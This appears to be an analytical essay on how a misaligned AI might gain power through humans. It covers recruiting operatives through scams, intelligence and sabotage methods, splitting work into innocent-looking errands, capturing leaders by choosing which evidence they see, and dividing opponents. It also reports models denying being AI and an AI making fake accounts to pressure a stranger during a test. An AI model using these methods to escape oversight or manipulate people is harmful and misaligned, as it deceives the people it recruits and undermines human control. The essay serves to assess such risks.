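In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June, and Brooks has also sued. The states still have to prove their claims, and even if a court ruled that OpenAI was careless, that would not show that its model had aims.

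### Could an AI do this on purpose?

Brooks spent three weeks on his delusion, and his work and family life suffered. So text alone can lead some people to act in ways that seriously harm their own lives, even if the model has no plan to manipulate them.

The chatbots' lack of a plan also limits what these cases show about manipulation. A sycophantic chatbot amplifies the beliefs its user brings to it. In Chandra's simulation, the chatbot had no preferred conclusion, and half its users became convinced of the truth when it always flattered them and could lie. An AI with a goal would have to choose which belief to push users toward.

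The same model gives a rough idea of how that might go. Suppose a chatbot that never lies always looks for an alarming item, whatever the user says. It finds one in 64% of rounds, so the user moves an average of 0.28 steps towards the falsehood per round. She needs 12 steps to reach 99% confidence, which takes about 43 rounds even without an unlucky start. If a friend also gives her one randomly chosen item per round, it takes about 150. Deliberate manipulation could therefore work on people who would never spiral by accident, especially if they consult nobody else. But this chatbot would often contradict its user, who might leave or notice that it always took the same side. The assistant that covertly argued for one policy for eight weeks barely changed its users' views.

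People in a spiral would also make poor accomplices. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper by clinicians, describes heavy users who lose sleep and withdraw from other people, which makes it hard to hold a job that gives them access to anything useful. Some also don't keep secrets. Brooks warned the authorities about what he thought was a world-changing secret, and in two of the 19 logs users felt they had to report their discoveries to the media, security agencies or scientific institutions.

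A few of the 19 came closer to doing what an AI might want. One tried to found a church. Several feared that the company behind their chatbot would erase it, and in some logs that fear grew into hostility towards AI developers, much as attachment to GPT-4o led people to protest. But most were alone with their chatbot, and no chatbot had brought them together.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied Brooks's transcript and told Fortune (2025) that the "human safety nets really seem not to have worked as intended". Brooks was trying to get people's attention, and a company might more easily miss a user who had agreed to keep a secret.

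## Could an AI recruit and direct human operatives?

An operative carries out tasks for a hidden principal, knowingly or not. Someone in a delusional spiral would do this badly, so an AI that needed to rent a building or move equipment would do better to approach ordinary people. Fraudsters and intelligence services have long recruited such people, and both now do much of it by text message, which an AI can also send. An AI could probably already get strangers to run small errands, but there is much less evidence that it could get them to commit serious crimes and keep quiet.

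### Confidence tricks, old and new

In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described how American gangs took fortunes from wealthy travellers. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia now run a very similar fraud, romance baiting, by text message. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with five victims and 145 people who had worked in these scams. Most of the workers were trafficking survivors.

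| Stage | Maurer's gangs | Romance baiting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | Look for rich travellers | Message strangers in bulk and drop the poor or wary ones |
| Winning trust | Befriend him on the journey | Send warm messages every day for weeks or months |
| Offering a profit | Introduce a man with inside knowledge of races or shares | Mention success with cryptocurrency and offer guidance |
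| Proving it | Let him win | Show him gains and let him withdraw some |
| Taking the money | Send him home to fetch all he can raise | Press him to make larger, urgent investments |
| Getting away | Hurry him out of town | Invent fees and frozen accounts until he gives up |

Americans reported losing about $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, according to the FBI. That total includes non-romance scams but excludes losses that victims never reported. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked accounts in four years.

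Victims stay partly because when they test the scheme by withdrawing some money, the withdrawal succeeds. The scammers also move the conversation early to a private app, away from the social media sites that might detect the fraud. After a victim has paid a lot, stopping means accepting that the money is gone and that the friend or lover never existed. The victims Maurer described had another reason to keep quiet, because they believed they were taking part in a swindle themselves.

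These frauds provide some of the evidence missing from the persuasion experiments, where participants risked £1 at most. They show that messages from a stranger can lead some people to hand over their savings. Police have also warned for years that some romance fraud victims become money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts, often without realising it. But the frauds don't show that most people are vulnerable, because scammers contact huge numbers of people and give up on anyone who rarely replies or keeps doubting them. The victims also expect to gain, which makes them easier to persuade than someone asked to take a risk for another's benefit.

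### An AI partner and a human one

Much of this work would suit an AI. In one Myanmar operation, 87% of the roughly 300 staff handled first contact and trust-building, mostly by text and from scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to sound more engaging and more like native speakers. Yet the insiders knew of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

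Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and told them that both partners were people. One was a university employee trained for six hours in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI made small typing mistakes, paused before replying and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

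Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. They also trusted the AI more overall and sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

A difference of six people is small, and would be statistically significant on a standard test only if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one more useful than the other. The human partners also did this as part of their ordinary jobs and had far less practice than real scammers.

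The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week. Some volunteers grew suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations, and when it forgot one person's name, an apology was enough. In a separate test, the researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked them 300 times in all whether they were an AI, and they never admitted it. Three commercial content filters flagged only a few of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, because friendly chat looks harmless, and they flagged those few for the wrong reasons.

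Syndicates give the last stage, when the victim has to part with a large sum, to senior specialists rather than junior staff, because the specialists can improvise when the victim resists. An AI recruiter would reach a similar point when it first asked for something dangerous or illegal. Asking someone to install an app is a poor test of how such a request would go.

### How intelligence services recruit

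*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how American intelligence officers recruit spies, whom they call agents. An officer first spots someone who might have useful access, then assesses that person's motives and reliability. Next, the officer builds a relationship with the person, asks them to spy, and trains and directs them. The cycle ends when the officer passes the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact.

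Intelligence officers traditionally sum up their agents' motives as money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money seems to matter most. In a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, money was the sole or main motive for 47% of those active in the earlier decades and 74% of those exposed in the 1980s.

Burkett thinks this list is too shallow and that it encourages officers to treat agents as flawed people to control. He uses the example of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, planning a single sale of a few names for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the Soviet officer who dealt with him, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the Soviets' only concern was his safety, and asked how they could protect him without knowing who might betray him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost every agent the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

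Burkett proposes replacing the old list with six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with what they have already done, agree with people they like, and copy what others do. Burkett also warns against coercion, because agents who spy under threat are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. An AI that blackmailed someone into helping would have the same problem.

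Burkett's evidence for his alternative is thin. The six principles are so broad that they can explain almost any decision to spy in hindsight, and they could also explain why someone loyal to colleagues they liked refused to spy. Much of Cialdini's evidence for them comes from everyday requests, such as a boy scout selling chocolate bars.

If Burkett is right, though, a chatbot would have some of a good recruiter's advantages. It regularly does people favours. Burkett wants an agent to see the officer as one of the few people who truly understand him, and some users already feel this way about their chatbots. An AI would have less authority. Burkett thinks the officer's presence, with an organisation behind it, constantly reassures an agent that he is doing the right thing. The CIA and Britain's MI6 could also promise the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky that they would look after him if he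 moved to the West.

An AI could recruit people by pretending to work for a country, which spies call recruiting under a false flag. The recruit would believe the AI's promises until someone tested them.

### Saboteurs hired by message

Russia's recent sabotage in Europe is the closest parallel to an AI hiring operatives, because many of the recruits never learn who is giving the orders. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), published by ICCT, a think tank that studies terrorism, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, vandalism and explosives plots. Poland had 31 of them. The table describes the 172 people in the paper's dataset.

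| Characteristic | Share of the 172 |
|---|---|
| No formal tie to Russian intelligence | about 95% |
| Worked with at least one other person | about 90% |
| Travelled to the target country for the job | about half |
| Had a criminal record | 26% |
| Clearly supported the Kremlin | 15% |
| Were under 18 | 6% |

Money was the recruits' main motive, and even most of those who supported the Kremlin accepted payment. The Geopost reports that pay usually ranged from a few dozen euros for vandalism to thousands for arson. Russian-backed Telegram channels posing as British right-wing extremists offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Recruits often began with a simple task for very little money, then moved on to bigger tasks for more pay.

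Some recruits were deceived about the purpose of the job as well as the client. After one arson attempt failed, the handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist group and falsely said that people of colour lived in the target house. An AI could tell lies like this at least as easily as a Russian officer can. Reporters for OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* chatted with one Telegram recruiting account and showed the transcript to five security agencies, four of which said it closely resembled real cases.

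Many recruits, however, came by routes other than a stranger's message. Friends recruited some of the young ones. Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often heard from somebody they had known before the war, and others were recruited through prisons. After European countries expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers, Moscow turned to former recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). An AI would lack these personal ties, though it could impersonate an old friend or cellmate in writing.

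Recruited saboteurs seem to fail often. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, and that using Wagner's people as intermediaries makes Russia's operations less competent and less secret. Nobody can calculate what share of recruits the police catch, because the data omit those who are never identified. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the authorities rarely learn who was responsible. Studies of known saboteurs may therefore make saboteurs as a whole look clumsier than they are.

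Russia reuses some of its low-level agents rather than treating them all as disposable. Schuurman (2026) analysed 145 such agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. In May 2026, Poland's security service said that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks (Associated Press, 2026). That shift would make sense if cheap recruits had proved too unreliable for more serious jobs.

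Russia can also tolerate unreliable recruits better than an AI could. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that even failed attacks create fear and drain security resources. A misaligned AI that tried and failed to obtain a hidden group of servers would gain nothing and would prompt a police investigation. Russia also survives when its recruits go to prison, whereas an AI's developer might shut the system down after one exposed plot.

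### When the employer is software

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. By July it said that more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn't Ready* (2026).

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks visible on the site on one day in February 2026. Software had posted at least 99 of them. The typical task paid $25 per worker and drew 29 applications. An account called "Clawdia" posted a task to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. An automated system posted seven tasks that required workers to phone an organisation and send the answers directly to a program. Another task required finding a named individual in San Francisco and approaching them in person.

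More than 30 tasks looked abusive, such as opening email accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews for $60 an hour. Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled almost every employer "human", including all 99 that had posted through software.

Posting through software doesn't prove that an AI chose the task, because a person can write a program that posts advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that they can't rule out a human behind any of these accounts. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, says that an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* disputed whether AI agents were really hiring people on the site. The founders' profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator now describes live uses of the site, such as a laundromat that an AI manages.

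The site also got little done in its first weeks. The 303 tasks had room for 12,049 workers, and employers had filled no more than about 2.5% of those places. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required, sent proof and never got paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days. The site shows that many people will apply to work for an unknown employer, possibly a machine, but it provides much less evidence about whether that employer could rely on them.

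Some of these problems would be easy for an AI to fix. It could pay promptly, describe tasks clearly and rehire the people who did them well. It could also use an ordinary freelance site, where workers already take jobs from clients they never meet.

### Employees of a fake institute

An organisation can also employ people for months without revealing who controls it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026) describes how Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America. The Social Research Center said that it studied relations between India and the region. The operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.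 OpenAI said that the staff apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The same operators posed as Peruvian education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that would suit Russian propaganda. According to the operators' own reports, some schools did so and sent back photographs. OpenAI rated the whole operation 5 on its six-point scale of reach, and it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting.

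People ran this operation. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write updates for their superiors. Lautman adds that some of those updates exaggerated the operation's successes. An AI with human subordinates could receive similarly exaggerated reports and would have to check them against other evidence.

Mia Clark's job doesn't seem to have required a body. She hired people, gave them work and paid them, and an AI with access to a bank account could do all of that remotely. Her staff had no reason to feel guilty or frightened, because their work was ordinary research. An AI that wanted equipment installed or a building leased could also set up a company and hire people who believed they were doing a normal job. This seems more plausible to me than persuading anyone to betray humanity, because the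 employees wouldn't need to know about the plan or approve of it.

### What an AI would do better

An intelligence officer can meet only a few agents a week. Burkett writes that for every hour an officer spends on the street, many more go into writing up meetings and planning the next ones. An AI could do this paperwork for thousands of recruits at once, in any common language, without confusing one cover story with another. Trained intelligence officers are not cheaper than a model, even if trafficked workers were in 2025.

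Finding candidates, the first step of the recruitment cycle, might also get easier. An officer has to guess who is in debt or angry with an employer, but a widely used assistant could search its own conversations for someone with the right job and grievance. It would still pick out many people who would refuse, as the earlier calculation showed.

AI systems may also try this without a human telling them to, since one made fake accounts to pressure a stranger during a test in July 2026.

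An AI's patience would matter as much as its speed. Suppose an AI splits a project into 20 harmless-looking errands and hires a stranger for each. Each worker has a 90% chance of doing the job and a 1% chance of reporting it to someone who investigates. If all the errands have to happen on the same day, the AI must hire spare workers in advance to cover for any who don't do the job.

| Workers per errand | Chance that every errand gets done | Chance that nobody reports it | Chance of both |
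|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 82% | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 55% | 54% |

A second worker for each errand helps a lot, but a third adds as much risk as it removes. An AI with no deadline could do better by hiring one person per errand and replacing only those who failed. This would take about 22 people in all, so the project would finish unreported about 80% of the time. The percentages are invented, but they show why a slow project such as renting servers suits unreliable workers much better than a coup does.

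### Where hired help falls short

Splitting a job into parts works only if each part looks innocent, such as delivering a parcel without knowing what is in it. Anyone asked to set fire to a warehouse would know it was a crime. For openly criminal tasks, an AI would have to raise its demands step by step, as Russia's recruiters do, or find people already willing to break the law. A quarter of the known saboteurs had criminal records, and people with records are more likely to be under police scrutiny.

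Human operatives may also be disloyal. Those who work for money can sell what they know, and they have good reason to talk if the police offer them a shorter sentence. Committed followers, like the Scientologists who infiltrated government agencies, may hold out for longer. Saboteurs in the same group could also identify one another, unless their handlers had kept them apart.

Payments also leave records. The Geopost notes that many of the cryptocurrency payments to saboteurs were easy to trace, although investigators often looked at them only after an arrest. The obvious response is to trace payments sooner, and Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) argues that Europe's defences should reflect that these people are recruited with money. An AI would also have to get the money, and a company that found its model paying strangers might investigate.

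An AI could get around identity checks by hiring a person to pass them. Some tasks on RentAHuman paid workers $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register with exchanges that verify each customer's identity. A bank that checks the documents of a real, willing customer may find nothing wrong, so it would have to notice later that someone else was controlling the account.

The site could at least have filtered out the crudest requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any task that moved the conversation to another app. Together, the rules caught 51 abusive tasks with one false alarm, but a careful employer could reword its advertisements to avoid them.

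An AI that hires strangers online also can't be sure who they are. A police officer can sign up for errands under a false name, do the first few well, and wait for the employer to ask for something worse.

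## Could AI advisers capture leaders?

Elite capture means gaining control of decisions by influencing the few people who make them. An AI that advises a head of government could do this without having to find strangers, pay them and rely on their silence, because the person it needs already has power and already comes to it for help.

Capturing a leader is more direct than swaying voters, since elected politicians may ignore what voters wanted. A president can order a military strike after hearing from a handful of people. If an adviser's influence looks like ordinary good advice, the leader also has no wrongdoing to confess.

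### How an adviser gains power

A leader can't read everything, so whoever summarises the papers decides much of what the leader knows. Whoever lists the options has influence too. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger joked about officials who offer a policymaker a choice of nuclear war, surrender or the present policy.

Drafting gives an AI influence because other people then have to argue for each change. It also lets an AI reach leaders who never use a chatbot themselves. In November 2026 the British government confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech before Prime Minister Andy Burnham delivered it, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. The government said nobody had used the suggestions.

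An AI adviser can become indispensable over time. If an AI analyses budgets so well that a ministry stops employing people who can do it, the minister can no longer check the AI's work or easily replace it.

An AI can also advise many people at once. If three of a minister's aides separately ask the same model a question, the minister hears three matching answers and may mistake them for independent confirmation. An AI might also try to influence the staff who supervise it, since they decide how much freedom it has.

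### The judge and the prosecutor

An adviser can steer even a leader who reasons perfectly and knows that the adviser is biased. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with an imaginary court case.

A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report the full result.

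Suppose there are 100 defendants. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge thinks each is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits them all. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
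| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions although only 30 defendants are guilty. He can't get more, because if the result pointed to guilt for 31 innocent people, the probability would drop to 30/61, just under 50%, and the judge would acquit everyone with that result.

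The judge understands all of this and still has no reason to decide differently, but the investigation hasn't made her verdicts any more accurate. She is right about 70 of the 100 people, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 she acquits, and she would have been right about just as many if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

She could protect herself with a higher standard of proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions, those of the 30 guilty people and three innocent ones.

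The judge could instead be a president who will bomb a site if it is at least 50% likely to be a weapons plant, and the prosecutor could be an AI that plans how to gather the intelligence. The AI wouldn't have to lie, because it could choose checks that every weapons plant and many harmless factories would fail.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result, whereas a misaligned AI might do both. But the freedom to lie would help it only against someone who didn't suspect it. A prosecutor who could report anything would always report guilt, and a judge who knew this would ignore him. A judge who wrongly believed the investigation was perfect would convict everyone it implicated, however many of them were innocent. A leader who has no idea how an AI chose its evidence is closer to this trusting judge than to the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

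### What a rival adviser changes

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney to the same trial. He wants an acquittal every time and can run his own tests. In the only stable outcome, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

Half of the 60 people whom the prosecutor's investigation pointed to are guilty. Suppose the defence runs a test that proves the guilt of just one. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty, or 49%, so the judge acquits all 59. Convictions fall from 60 to one, whereas the prosecutor would have got 30 by revealing everything. Whenever one side leaves the judge unsure, the other can gain by revealing a little more.

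This works because the attorneys want opposite things. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) also considers a terrorism trial in which both attorneys would rather not reveal whether the CIA obtained a confession through torture, since terrorists could use the answer to plan their training. If both care enough about this, the judge may never learn the whole truth, and if they could make a deal, they would reveal nothing. The paper found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. A leader who consults two AIs gains little if they are copies of one model, or if both would benefit from the same mistake.

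Wu and Ye (2021), in an experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a simple version with 197 students. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and one player guessed its colour. An adviser who earned money only if the player guessed red chose whether to give the player an accurate colour detector, a slanted one that showed a fifth of the blue balls as red, or no evidence.

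Advisers working alone chose the slanted detector 66% of the time, and when it indicated red, the other player usually guessed red. Adding a rival who earned money for a guess of blue raised the share of correct guesses from 86% to 93%, but the first adviser still chose the slanted detector more often than any other. About three quarters of the gain in information came from the rival's own evidence, so competition did little to make the first adviser more honest. A real leader would therefore need a rival adviser with independent access to the facts, not just an aide who comments on the AI's summary.

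### Leaders who already consult AI

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a "second opinion". Thanh Danh (2025) quotes him in *AI in government?* as asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he entered no sensitive information, according to the Guardian report on which Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role* is based.

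In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) contrasts him with Donald Trump, who said he uses AI but didn't want to say how.

Time magazine has since described one such use, in a passage reproduced in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). In December 2025, Trump reportedly spent hours in the Oval Office asking Grok questions while Elon Musk, whose company makes it, was there. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and he "came away thinking Grok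 was ingenious".

The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. The episode better illustrates how an adviser earns trust, since one successful prediction apparently impressed Trump a great deal. If Grok did influence him, Musk was the obvious person to have gained from it.

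Albania seems to have gone furthest, but much of this is show. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would clean up procurement, the awarding of government contracts. In a later speech, published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new system. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee steps such as evaluating bids, but people would still make the decisions. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

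Critics worry more about the people behind Diella than about the software. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen. An official who wanted to favour a company could say that a machine had assessed the bids.

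In a 2025 survey of 300 executives at large American companies, 44% said they would let AI advice override a decision they had already planned. The survey was commissioned by SAP, a software company that sells AI to such companies, and executives may be less willing to defer to AI in practice than they say.

### Do leaders and experts resist better?

Politicians seem no better than the public at resisting common errors of judgement. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep investing in a failing project and to stick with whichever policy the question described as the status quo. The wording of a problem also strongly affected which risks they would take. An adviser who controls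 the wording could exploit all these tendencies. However, the politicians answered alone, without the staff who might have pointed out their errors.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Heads of government are rarely experts in what they have to decide, so they may be more like the least experienced readers.

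In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants, including 1,345 civil servants, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because an AI adviser that leaders trusted as much as a human expert would already have plenty of influence.

Over-reliance on AI may already have caused a close call. In a letter to Trump of 28 October 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited press reports that the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. According to the press, officials then discovered that the analyst who wrote the intelligence report had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The Democrats are the president's opponents and had reasons to stress the danger.

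Today's chatbots may be more likely to tell leaders what they want to hear than to push them towards a goal of the AI's own. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". That could cause terrible decisions, but the leader would still set the direction. A misaligned AI could use flattery to advance its own goal by choosing which of a leader's half-formed ideas to praise.

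### A story about a company chief

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* imagines how advice could turn into control. It is a story, so it can illustrate how this might happen but is not evidence that anyone could do it.

In the story, the chief of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside. In 2027 he orders an unmonitored AI to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company. Some members think about grabbing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It then helps persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into one, which removes its rivals.

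By late 2028 the AI is advising nearly every ambitious person. It writes their speeches and tells them what to post, but it does this better for the chief and his allies, and it quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. One of the chief's allies wins the presidency, and the chief gradually replaces the president's advisers with his own people, without ever needing a coup.

The AI Futures Project's team put the chance of a company chief becoming dictator through AI at 2% to 20%, if no AI takes over first. The story also assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend but can't reliably check which goals an AI has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief wants power. The lack of a reliable check also endangers the chief, because he couldn't inspect his own AI's goals, and a chief whose AI is using him would look "basically identical from the outside" to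 one whose AI is loyal.

The story works because no other AI can fill the role that the defence attorney had in the trial. Rival companies ask to have their own AIs examine the leading one, but it is capable enough to fool them. If several companies had equally good models, a senator who suspected bad advice could ask a different company's model.

### Why capture would be hard

There is no documented case of an AI capturing a government. Leaders have ministers, officials, party colleagues and relatives who compete for their attention and would be glad to expose a rival's bad advice. Leaders also want to stay in power, so they are likely to drop an adviser whose advice repeatedly loses them support. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) thinks there is no simple way to monitor whether leaders use AI well. She argues that the more powerful leaders are, the more they need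 a network around them that holds that power to account.

A South Korean case shows how other institutions can check a human adviser's influence over a leader. President Park Geun-hye let a friend with no official post, Choi Soon-sil, edit her speeches and influence government business. After journalists found drafts of the speeches on a tablet computer in 2016, huge crowds protested, parliament impeached Park, and the constitutional court removed her the following March. Choi gained real influence simply by being trusted, which supports the fear that an adviser could capture a leader. But she lost it within months of exposure because it depended on Park, whom parliament and the court could remove.

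An AI might be harder to expose than Choi was. She used her position to get money for herself and favours for her daughter, which left evidence. An AI that sought only a looser safety rule or a larger data centre might never make a request that looked corrupt, especially if its maker's lobbyists already wanted the same thing.

The lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that is easier to notice. Leaders have used capable chatbots for only a few years, and mostly in private. The House Democrats argue that federal law requires the White House to keep its official exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. Investigators could use such records to compare the advice with the decisions that followed, but they would have to research each question themselves to find out what a chatbot had left out.

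## Could an AI divide its opponents, and who would join it willingly?

An AI that had won over one leader would still face everyone else who could stop it. If its opponents could defeat it only by acting together, it might survive by making a separate deal with one of them. Some people might also side with it knowingly, because they admired it, pitied it, hated humanity or wanted something it could give them.

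### How a small offer breaks an alliance

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, asked how dictators such as Mobutu in Zaire could rob nearly everyone and stay in power. They argue that each group needs other groups' help to remove the ruler. If one group proposes a revolt, the ruler can seize that group's wealth and share it with the group whose help the rebels need. Everyone foresees this, so nobody proposes a revolt and the ruler rarely has to pay.

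Cason and Mui tested a simple game of this kind in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). The game works just as well with an AI as the ruler. Suppose countries A and B each earn 8 a year. The AI can take 6 from a country unless both countries resist, and resisting costs 1 whether or not it succeeds. This table shows what each country keeps if the AI attacks both.

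| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7 | A 1, B 2 |
| A gives in | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Resisting is worthwhile for A if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that B will too, so attacking both countries is risky for the AI. The AI could instead attack only A and pay B 1 to stay out of the way.

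| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7 | A 1, B 9 |
| A gives in | A 2, B 8 | A 2, B 9 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A can see this, so it gives in too and keeps only 2. The AI wouldn't even need to pay B. A believable promise to leave B alone would be enough, because B would keep 8 by standing aside and only 7 by helping A.

### What would hold the alliance together

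A treaty that fined B more than 2 for deserting could fix this. B would then do better by resisting, so A could count on its help and the AI would have no reason to attack. A could also outbid the AI by promising B 3 for its help. A would then keep 4 instead of 2, and B would have 10 instead of 9. In Cason and Mui's game, half of what the ruler seizes is lost, so A can outbid the AI even if the AI offers B everything it gains. If nothing were lost, the AI could win the bidding.

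B might also help A because it fears being attacked next. Suppose B is sure that A will resist and that resisting together would end the threat for good. Over two years, B would keep 7 + 8 = 15 by resisting. By giving in, it would keep 9 + 8 = 17 if the AI left it alone in the second year, but only 9 + 2 = 11 if the AI attacked. B should therefore resist if it thinks the chance of a later attack is more than one in three. An AI that was good at persuasion would concentrate on convincing B that no later attack was coming.

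*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) describes several ways a ruler can divide its opponents, including bribing them, punishing them for cooperating and sabotaging their communication. Cason and Mui's experiments suggest that communication matters a great deal. In these experiments, 522 people played for money in groups of three, and the leader of each group could take money from the other two members.

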